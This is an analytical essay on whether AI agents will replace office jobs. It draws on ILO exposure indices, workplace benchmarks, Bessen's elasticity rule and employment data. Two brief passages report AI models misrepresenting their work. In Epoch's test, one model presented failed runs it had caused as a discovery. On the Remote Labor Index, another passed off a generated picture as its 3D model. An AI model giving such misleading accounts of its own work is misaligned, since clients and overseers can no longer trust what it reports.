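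The researchers infer that poor countries could feel the disruption sooner than the productivity gains. The disruption would affect a small group, but clerical jobs are among the better jobs in these economies and have long offered women a way into paid work. However, the researchers also found that people in poorer countries do fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title elsewhere. Exposure scores that ignore this difference, including the ILO's, overstate AI's likely effect there.

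According to the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*, published in July 2026, 22.9% of workers in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), or nearly 80 million people, are in exposed occupations. Gradient 4 occupations employ 3.3% of workers (4.8% of women and 2.3% of men). The overall shares are very close to the global shares but vary widely within the region. In Singapore, 42.2% of workers are exposed.

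Employment in the exposed occupations rose from about 66 million people in 2017 to 74 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 80 million in 2025. It grew by an average of 1.6 million a year before 2022 and 2 million a year afterwards. Growth in Gradient 4 slowed after 2022, though the gradient's share of all jobs still rose. Among workers under 25, however, employment in highly exposed occupations fell markedly in the Philippines and Thailand. In August, a separate ILO report, covered in Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026), raised wider concerns about first jobs.

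These figures count against any claim that desk jobs were already vanishing everywhere in 2025. They are much weaker evidence of what happens once employers use AI heavily, because few employers in the region do. In a survey of firms in Singapore, the region's richest economy, 71.5% had not started to adopt AI by early 2026, and only 3.8% had built it into their core business. Across the region, the report found relatively little use of Anthropic's Claude for office and administrative work, although exposure is highest there. ASEAN economies are also moving towards services, which creates office jobs with or without AI. The ILO doesn't claim that AI caused the growth, and it accepts that larger losses could follow once firms fully integrate AI.

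The timing of the data is also a problem. The regional total for 2025 is an estimate, and the latest detailed figures for the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam are from 2023 or 2024, so they predate much of the software Musk was talking about.

### An index for AI agents

That software consists largely of AI agents, which use other programs to carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. People in the 2025 survey answered questions about a different kind of tool. The introduction they read described AI that could write text, translate, read aloud, write code and produce or recognise images, with ChatGPT as the main example. The ILO still used the 2025 index in its report on ASEAN and doesn't appear to have published one for agents.

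*The OECD AI exposure measure* tries to look 5 to 10 years ahead. It compares AI's abilities in nine areas, including social and physical ones, with what each occupation requires, so that it can be updated as AI improves. Like the ILO's index, it places current AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work.

In October 2026, the Colombian researchers Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate 18,796 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. *The Delegation Divide* rates each task by how much of it a worker could hand over to the AI agents then on the market. At the top level, the agent completes the whole task to a standard a competent worker would accept, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result. One level down, the agent does substantial parts, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the work before anyone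 uses it.

Worldwide, people spend 35.2% of their task time on work that AI agents could do at least in part, and 2.5% on tasks they could hand over completely. Full handover was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The obstacles to it that the researchers recorded include physical constraints, legal requirements for a person's signature, reliance on personal trust, and systems that agents normally can't access.

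This index improves on the ILO's by weighting tasks by importance and frequency. Like the ILO's, it has the weakness of relying on ratings from AI models, although a person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers agreed with them closely. It ranks occupations much as an older measure of exposure to language models does, with a correlation of 0.93. The arrival of agents seems to have changed how much of a job AI can do more than which jobs are exposed.

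The 2.5%, which is based on technology almost two years newer than the ILO's, supports the ILO's premise that nearly every job still needs people for something. But like the 3.3%, it is a share of all work, most of which isn't done at a desk. The ratings also describe what agents could do if employers used them. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which compares the tasks in each occupation with instructions for agents that people have shared on the software site GitHub, treats technical feasibility as necessary for adoption but not enough to explain where it happens.

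The 35.2% may matter more for headcount, because checking the accounts an AI agent prepares is an essential role but may take far fewer bookkeepers than preparing them did.

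## Can AI do a whole desk job or only parts of it?

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI could do. Several research groups and companies have given AI models actual office work and had people judge the results. No model has yet shown that it can do a whole desk job, but scores on these tests are rising quickly, and the parts that AI can already do may be enough for employers to cut staff.

### A research office tests its own jobs

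Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, which are stricter conditions than new staff face in most offices.

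Epoch's graders checked the work on each task against a list of requirements. In October, the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. The two November models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in office work.

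A model can score 82% and still fail every task, because it can miss at least one requirement in each. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. If the chance rises to 93%, it will do so about half the time. A fairly small improvement in the average score can therefore produce a sudden jump in the amount of work that needs no correction.

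The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and their worst mistakes were errors of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. Astra limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, though not of an employee.

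AI passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief and files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI agent gets the same brief, and three reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

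When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

Some of the increase comes from a more generous set-up. In 2025 the testers spent no more than $30 per project, but they allowed Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours. They also added another AI agent to criticise the work until it found nothing more to fix or the money ran out. Employers could do the same, so the improvement is real. But the $150 limit, which isn't an average, is not far below the $200 that a freelancer charged for the median project. Musk's argument relies on copies of an AI being cheap, and the best AI is not yet very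 cheap for this kind of work.

Some failures were hard to spot. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was actually a crude, untextured shape. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

The index is an imperfect guide to desk jobs as a whole. Many of its projects involve design, video or 3D modelling, which few office workers do, so it may understate how well AI handles text and spreadsheets. On the other hand, it excludes all work that needs direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring. It includes nothing like the bookkeeper's phone calls, even though Musk expects AI to answer phones early on.

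### Why the scores differ so much

On other tests of professional work, the best models score anywhere from 12% to over 75%. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 mostly digital occupations, with tasks such as writing a report to a police chief about buying new rifles. In software development, graders usually preferred the work of that year's best models to that of human professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Agents at the time failed almost every task on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributed the difference to the content and context of the tasks.

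An employer who needs only adequate work can also hand far more of it to AI than one whose clients expect excellence. Researchers at MIT FutureTech collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI's answers to text-based tasks. According to MIT Sloan, AI's work was minimally sufficient, with no need for edits, for about 50 to 75% of the tasks. But the chance that workers rated an answer "superior" never exceeded 50%, Fortune reported in April.

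Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, tests agents on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a person several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test of very difficult work such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, on which the best score at the time was 12%. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, where many people have desk jobs, so a low score on GDPx is weak evidence about whether AI could process an insurance claim.

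OSWorld 2.0 is a more direct test of Musk's "self-driving computer", because it measures how well AI operates ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, took roughly 40 minutes per task, and can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. That work makes up a large part of many clerical jobs. But a clerk who got more than a quarter of such tasks wrong would not keep the job for long, and an employer using the model would need somebody to find its mistakes.

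### Software

AI has come closest to doing a whole job in software development. Developers can train a model on programming by letting it write many programs while a computer checks whether each one works. They have no automatic way to check whether advice to a client is good.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the estimated time skilled people need to do it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

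The time horizon of the best models (the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person) had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would have grown from 12 hours in February to about 68 hours by December. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, but agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

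The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

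A horizon describes a 50% chance of success, which few managers would accept, so a long one doesn't mean that an employer can leave an agent alone for a week. Work inside a company is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

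The measure also doesn't carry over well to other desk jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. In the MIT FutureTech study, making a text task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. In much office work, AI's success seems to depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

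People who build software disagree about whether AI can do a programmer's whole job. After extensive early use of GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best overall score on GDPx but did badly at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

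The work left for developers is mostly deciding what a program should do, choosing between possible designs, and noticing when a program runs without errors but does the wrong thing. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

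METR found a similar weakness when it extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update in full. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Researchers spend little of their week deciding what is worth measuring, but the rest of their work depends on that decision.

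### Bottlenecks

When AI speeds up some steps of a job, the remaining steps limit how much gets done. Suppose a programmer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 hours deciding what to write and checking it. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the programmer could finish only 2.5 times as much, because every piece of software would still need its share of the 16 hours. A faster AI wouldn't raise that limit. (Computer engineers call the same rule Amdahl's law.)

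Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which in a 40-hour week is enough time to do about 21% more work. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

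The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates, but it shows how AI can save a lot of time without a matching increase in finished work, even if the longer list of ideas is useful. Much of the testing also happens in laboratories, where Musk would expect progress to be slower. Most desk jobs don't involve laboratory work, but they have other slow steps, such as waiting for a client to find a receipt.

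This argument gives some support to the view that desk jobs will last. An employer that wants more output has to hire people for the slow step, and those people become more valuable.

### How few people the remaining parts need

Even if AI does only part of a job, it can reduce the number of workers needed when the employer doesn't want more output. If AI does a share *s* of the hours, a worker has to supply only the remaining 1 − *s*, so one worker can do the work of 1/(1 − *s*) people. That makes five people if AI does 80% of the hours, and twenty if it does 95%.

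This assumes that nobody has to check what AI does. Let *c* be the time needed to check and correct AI's work, as a fraction of the time the work would take by hand. One worker can then do the work of 1/(1 − *s* + *cs*) people. The table compares no checking (*c* = 0) with *c* = 0.25 for an office that had 100 workers and still has the same amount of work.

| Share of hours AI does | People whose work one worker can do, no checking | Workers needed, no checking | People whose work one worker can do, with checking | Workers needed, with checking |
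|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 80 | 1.2 | 85 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 | 1.6 | 63 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 95% | 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 100% | No limit | 0 | 4 | 25 |

If nobody checks the AI's work, the last few percentage points matter most. Raising AI's share of the hours from 80% to 95% cuts the office from 20 workers to five. If people check the work, the same improvement cuts it from 40 workers to 29, and the office always needs at least 25.

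Checking is therefore a bottleneck that protects many jobs, and AI can't yet do it well enough to take over. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

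This protection could weaken quickly, even if AI learns no new tasks. Once mistakes become rare, an employer may check only a sample of the work. If AI does 95% of the hours and checking its work falls from a quarter of the time that work originally took to a twentieth, one worker can do the work of about ten people instead of 3.5.

Real offices can't divide work this neatly. A small firm with one bookkeeper can't employ a tenth of one, although it can send its accounts to an outside company that serves many firms. The calculation also holds the amount of work fixed, but customers may buy more when the price falls. If the work doesn't grow, though, an occupation can be transformed, as the ILO predicts, and still lose far more than half its jobs, which is the share cut by the firm that kept two of its four bookkeepers.

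### Musk's deadline

Musk's deadline for digital human emulation is the end of 2026, less than four weeks away, and the public evidence is clearly against him. The best model at Epoch still needed correction on every task. In the best published result on the Remote Labor Index, which is five months old, the AI failed on five projects out of six. A company could have a better system that it hasn't released, but Musk has not shown that xAI has one.

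Some well-informed people think the gap is small. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answered "almost". That is a lower standard than Musk's, which covers anything a person can do at a computer. Mollick adds that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

Musk looks wrong about the date, but maybe not by much. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose to more than six times its starting level in less than a year. These results also give little reason to think that the tasks that needed people in 2025 will always need them. For now, the ILO's premise that people have to do part of almost every job is correct.

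To settle the question, researchers would have to test AI on whole jobs. They could pick perhaps 50 desk occupations at random, to avoid favoring work that is easy to grade. Employers in those occupations could each put an AI agent in a post for six months, where it would have to deal with the phone calls, the colleagues and the unclear instructions. Managers would check its work no more than they check a new employee's, and would record every hour a person spent helping it.

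If the agents did as well as people in similar jobs and needed almost no help in any of the occupations, Musk would be right about what AI can do, even if his timing was wrong. If they kept failing at the same tasks year after year while improving at everything else, the ILO would have the evidence it now lacks that AI can't do some desk work. If they needed a person for one hour in every twenty, the job would survive, as the ILO expects, but 19 out of every 20 people who do it would not be needed unless customers wanted more of the work.

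## Does cheaper office work mean fewer office workers?

If one bookkeeper with AI can do the work of two, a firm will keep all its bookkeepers only if its customers want twice as much bookkeeping. They may well want more, since it should get cheaper. Economists measure this response by the *price elasticity of demand* (ε), the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A 1% price cut raises purchases by 0.5% if ε is 0.5, and by 2% if ε is 2.

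### The elasticity rule

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) used elasticity to work out when automation adds or removes jobs in an industry. Suppose an industry has L workers who each produce A units of work for a wage w. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to cost, the price is p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, which take L = D(p)/A workers to produce.

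If AI makes each worker g times as productive, the price of their work falls to 1/g of its old level. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price, purchases rise by a factor of g^ε. But each worker produces g times as much, so employment changes by a factor of g^ε ÷ g, or g^(ε − 1).

The table gives employment as a multiple of its old level. The last column roughly matches a case where AI does 80% of the hours and nobody checks its work.

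| Elasticity (ε) | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

The dividing line is ε = 1 because customers' total spending then stays the same when the price falls. In this simple industry all the money goes on wages, so employment rises if total spending rises and falls if it falls. A better AI makes the change in employment bigger but doesn't reverse it. Bessen concludes that faster technical change can create jobs faster, as long as demand is elastic enough and AI doesn't replace people completely.

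The rule's assumptions mostly make the outcome for workers look better than it would be in practice. The rule treats labour as the only cost, which it rarely is. If wages make up half the price and the other costs stay the same, making workers 1.5 times as productive cuts the price by a sixth instead of a third. With ε = 2, employment then falls by 4% instead of rising by 50%, and the industry adds jobs only if ε exceeds about 2.2. The rule also assumes that firms pass on the whole saving to customers. If firms keep it as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and a third of the jobs disappear whatever the elasticity.

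The rule's most important condition is that AI can't do the extra work by itself, so each additional client still needs some of a bookkeeper's time. If new clients need none, demand can grow tenfold without creating a job.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticities change as products get cheaper. Bessen made what he calls very rough estimates for three American industries, early and late in their history:

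| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price fell, they bought it for other uses too, such as curtains. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Once people had all the cloth they wanted, further gains in output per worker began to destroy jobs. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

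Whether desk jobs grow or shrink therefore depends partly on how much office work people want but can't afford. Software seems to have the most room to grow, since many small businesses have never been able to pay for a custom program. Bookkeeping seems to have much less, because a business needs only one set of accounts however cheap they become. Legal work probably falls between the two. Many people go without a lawyer because of the cost, but a company that already has its contracts checked may not want them checked twice.

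These are guesses based on the nature of the work, though there is some evidence for law. Bessen reports that the number of paralegals grew as firms bought software to search documents for lawsuits. But that software did one part of the job, and the evidence predates generative AI. For bookkeeping, a useful early sign would be whether clients' total spending on it rises or falls as the price drops.

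The simple rule doesn't account for speed. Cloth took well over a century to go from scarce to plentiful. If AI cuts the cost of a service very quickly, customers could get as much as they want within a few years, and cheaper work would create jobs only briefly. For this reason, Bessen's 2019 analysis covered only the following ten or twenty years.

### Human computers

Musk's example of people who did arithmetic on paper shows what happens when a machine takes over a whole job. Demand for arithmetic grew enormously as its price fell, and a phone now does more calculations in a second than a building full of clerks could do in a year. None of that growth created work for the clerks, because machines did all the arithmetic.

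Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons. Telegraph operators, for example, lost their jobs because people stopped sending telegrams. (Human computers aren't in the count, presumably because the census put them under a broader heading.) The finding supports the ILO's expectation that occupations rarely vanish, but it doesn't show that they keep employing many people.

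*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author (2026), gives reasons why an occupation could also move quite suddenly from partial to complete automation. In many jobs every part has to go right, just as a cook has to follow the whole recipe. If AI does some of the tasks well, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which makes the whole result more valuable and can raise the worker's pay.

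But an employer gains most from automating the last task that needs a person, because only that step saves the whole salary. Software that costs $10 million to install may be worth buying if it removes the last human task in a job, but not if it removes one of twenty. A reader commenting under the essay concludes that these workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. If that is right, desk jobs could disappear "like lightning", as Musk claims, after several years in which the ILO's forecast looked correct.

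### Bank tellers

Economists usually answer the story of the human computers with the story of bank tellers. Cash machines took over the most common parts of a teller's job, yet teller jobs didn't disappear. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. First, between 1988 and 2004, the average American urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%. Second, tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services, which banks call "relationship banking".

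Together, the two figures imply a small loss of jobs, because 65% of the staff per branch in 1.43 times as many branches is 93% of the original number of tellers. The national total rose slightly over a similar period, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, according to Econlife (2015), while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. These figures support the claim that teller jobs held up, but not that cash machines caused a boom in them.

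The case is also a rough test of the elasticity rule. The number of tellers per branch fell by a factor of about 1.54 and the number of branches rose by a factor of 1.43, so ε would be about 0.83 if the price had fallen in proportion. The true value could be higher, because a branch has costs other than tellers, so the price probably fell by less. It could also be lower, because deregulation had also made it easier for banks to open branches, as the economist David Autor noted in a passage quoted in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026).

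After 2010, however, the number of tellers fell. Oks reports that the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. Counts that include part-time workers show a smaller fall, which Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts at nearly 30% since 2010. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, there were 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, and the bureau expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035.

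Oks blames the smartphone. Once people could pay bills and deposit cheques from home, they stopped visiting bank branches, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the closures to online banking and mobile deposits, and expects better cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite the growth in teller jobs as an example of how workers adapt to new technology. But that adaptation lasted only until customers no longer needed the branch, and the later decline in jobs makes the example less reassuring. The decline doesn't fit Musk's account very well either, because no machine took over everything a teller did, and customers now do much of the work themselves.

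The same thing could happen to other desk jobs. According to AI Directory's summary of his Financial Times column, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that people should ask whether customers can do without hiring someone for a job, rather than whether a machine can do it. A shop owner who photographs receipts and lets AI sort them may keep better accounts than before without paying a bookkeeper. Demand for accounts would then rise while demand for accountants fell.

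### Displacement and new tasks

People who lose work in one occupation or industry may find it in another. The best-known model of how that happens comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a list of tasks, and employers choose whether people or machines do each one. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company, whose tasks include design, knitting, accounting and sales.

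Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (the *displacement effect*). It also lowers costs, so the economy produces more, and some of that extra output requires tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines, such as writing software or running a website. These raise the demand for labour (the *reinstatement effect*).

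Automation can raise or lower total wages, which equal labour's share of income multiplied by total income. If automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%, total income has to grow by about 11% to keep total wages the same, unless new tasks raise the share again.

A mediocre machine can harm workers more than an excellent one. If an AI phone service is only slightly cheaper than the clerks it replaces, the clerks lose their jobs and the economy barely grows. A much better service would displace the same clerks but save enough money to create demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because workers were displaced faster, new tasks were created more slowly, and productivity growth slowed.

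In one simulation, from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if AI creates no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks fully balance automation.

History gives some reason to expect new tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Among professionals, the figure was 74%. Some of those titles must be new names for old work, or narrower specialities within it, and they took 78 years to accumulate. Still, a great deal of modern office work is probably new.

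New jobs also tend to appear at different firms from those where jobs disappear. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. Part of this difference arises because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. Even so, counting jobs only at existing firms would have missed the overall growth in employment.

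Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, also modelled how the speed of change affects employment. In their simulation, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, because firms need time to expand and launch new products. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by about 0.25% and then recover. Whether Musk is right about speed therefore matters a great deal for how much people suffer during the transition, even if the economy ends up with the same number of jobs.

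They also point to studies that find 10 to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help people start one. That is encouraging, but a founder who uses AI for accounts, the website and customer emails may not need to hire anyone.

### If AI does the new tasks too

Those who expect replacement have a strong answer to this history. If AI is a general substitute for labour, as Amodei argues, it could also do the new tasks, perhaps as soon as they exist. The new work that people create would then go to more copies of the AI. The model of new tasks doesn't rule this out, because it assumes without giving a reason that people will be better at those tasks.

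Some of the economists behind the optimistic evidence take this possibility seriously. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but they also consider a future in which human labour is completely obsolete. Pascual Restrepo, who co-developed the model of new tasks, has worked out what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work.

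*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computing power keeps growing and divides work into two kinds. The first kind, such as producing energy or advancing science, is essential to growth, and AI eventually takes part in all of it. The economy can grow without the second kind, and some of it may be left entirely to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune led with the reassuring part, reporting that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough.

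Restrepo's model is less reassuring about pay, because nobody in it can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If a computer can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $15, an employer won't pay a bookkeeper $20. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed today's, but they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Customer support is one of Restrepo's examples of work that growth may not depend on, and it's the job Musk expects AI to take over first.

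These results concern the very long run, give no dates, and follow from an assumption that Musk also makes. They separate two claims that he tends to treat as one. Even if AI can do every job, some people may still have one, though their jobs won't necessarily pay them a growing share of what the economy produces.

### Human contact, trust and legal responsibility

The usual reply is that customers will pay for a person even when a machine is just as good. Bessen argued in 2015 that financial advisers reassure clients when markets fall, and that software that diagnoses a patient correctly can't guide them through a hard decision. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate*, optimists expect AI to make society so much richer that demand for this kind of work grows.

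Restrepo doubts that human contact is a permanent barrier. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. Some people surely would, because they want to be understood by another person as well as to get better, but probably few of them would care whether a person handled an invoice.

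Banking suggests that such preferences can fade. Oks recounts that when Citibank installed cash machines in 1977, a New York Times reporter found that most customers at a branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. They soon changed their minds, because the machines were faster and open all night. A machine transaction cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for one with a teller. Later, many of the customers tellers were supposed to build relationships with stopped visiting branches.

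Legal responsibility is a firmer barrier. More computing power can make an AI better at accounting, but it can't make the AI liable for a false statement or give it a licence. Where the law requires a qualified person's signature, a qualified person will still have to sign unless the law changes.

The number of jobs this protects depends on how long it takes to sign responsibly. If an accountant used to spend 20 hours preparing a set of accounts and now spends two hours checking an AI's version, the same accountant can take responsibility for ten times as many clients. The rule then applies with g = 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, about two-thirds of the accountants would lose their jobs, even though the law still required a human to sign the accounts.

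## What employment and wage data show for the economy as a whole

Musk told Rogan in October 2025 that desk jobs "are being eliminated" at a very rapid pace. More than a year later, US employment data show little sign of this. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's job count is mostly noise, and the trend before it was improving. In September, the economist Guy Berger reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) that layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year, and that job advertisements on Indeed had risen above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years.

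Musk expected people who lost desk jobs to find other work, so low unemployment doesn't refute his claim. A better test is how fast people are leaving the occupations whose work AI can do.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University has been running that test since 2025. Its researchers use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They take each occupation's share of all jobs in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and measure how far the shares have moved since. If *s*ᵢ(0) is the share of occupation *i* at the start and *s*ᵢ(*t*) its share in a later month, the *dissimilarity index* is

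D = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ᵢ(0)|

Suppose a town has 20 clerks, 30 nurses and 50 cooks, and later has 15, 33 and 52. The changes are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, and half of that is 5. At least 5% of the workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. (The formula halves the sum because a worker who moves appears in it twice, as one occupation's loss and another's gain.)

The researchers made the same calculation for the periods when computers and the internet were arriving in workplaces. Their first results, published in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, reports that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure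 to AI had stayed about the same, and people from exposed occupations did not make up a growing share of the unemployed.

Musk also expected AI to replace jobs much faster than computers had. Over AI's first three years, the mix of occupations changed about as fast as it had with computers. This gives little support to "like lightning", but the eventual change could still be large, since computers took decades to transform office work.

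The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 reached much the same result with another year of data. The lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix of occupations still did not clearly follow AI's arrival (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). AI improved greatly during that year, so the lack of any clear change is more informative than the first result.

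Friedman, who writes a newsletter on AI and the economy, objects that the index misses changes inside a job because the government's job categories don't record them. A bookkeeper who has stopped entering invoices and spends most of the week on the phone is still counted as a bookkeeper. The index could therefore stay steady during a great deal of what the ILO calls transformation. It could also miss losses spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, all the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero, although the unemployment figures would show the losses.

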